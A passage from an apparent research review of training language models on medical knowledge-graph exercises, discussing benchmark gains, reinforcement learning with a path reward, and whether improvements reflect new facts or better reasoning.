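| Gastroparesis, 5 | 87.0% | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| Diabetes, 3 | 89.0% | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| Diabetes, 4 | 86.1% | 93.0% | 95.7% |
| Diabetes, 5 | 81.2% | 89.8% | 91.9% |

Single-triple exercises produced more than half of the improvement in every row. This fits the experiments with invented couples, where models could combine separately learned facts once they wrote out the steps. Neighbouring triples added 1.6 to 2.7 points. They show the model how nearby facts relate, but they also add information to each exercise, so the benefit may come from the extra information rather than the connections.

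Fonseka and Jha then used reinforcement learning with a path reward on about 5,500 one- and two-hop exercises, but it added only 0.1 to 1.2 points. It added 1.3 to 3.3 points when they first spent nine or ten rounds finding single facts the model still got wrong and writing extra exercises about them. Gaps in single facts therefore seem to limit what the model can learn from reinforcement learning. They again did not compare the path reward with a correctness reward alone, so the path reward's share of these gains is unknown.

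### New facts or better reasoning

The exercises could help by teaching facts, improving how a model reasons, or familiarising it with this kind of exam question. QwQ and Qwen3 could already reason in writing, so the exercises did not have to teach this from scratch.

QwQ-Med-3 gained 10 to 20 points on ICD-Bench but changed little on four other medical tests. With majority voting, its score rose from 71.6% to 73.3% on one standard test and from 91.6% to 92.9% on another, barely changed on a third, and fell from 87.1% to 85.4% on the fourth. Dedhia and colleagues say that these four tests mostly require recall, but the contrast still suggests that much of the benefit from the exercises is specific to the graph's facts or its style of question, rather than a general improvement in medical reasoning.

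Kansal and Jha offer some evidence against a purely factual explanation. Their model answered 82.0% of questions correctly when the path shared no triples with any training exercise, and 78.4% when it shared a chain of three, though the second group had only about 37 questions. These figures also measure the trained model's accuracy rather than how much training improved it, and the questions with no overlap may have been easier from the start.

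Individual answers can be hard to classify too. In one example, a boy has polyps in his colon and dilated blood vessels on his lips. The original QwQ's reasoning identifies the correct disease, an inherited disorder of the blood vessels, and links it to the correct option. It then rejects the disease on the grounds that patients with it don't get such polyps. Dedhia and colleagues present this as a failure to combine known facts, but the model could equally lack the fact that the polyps and the disorder can occur together.

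Training a model on exercises from an unrelated graph, such as one about law, would help distinguish between these explanations. It would give the model the same practice with paths and exam questions, but none of the medical facts.
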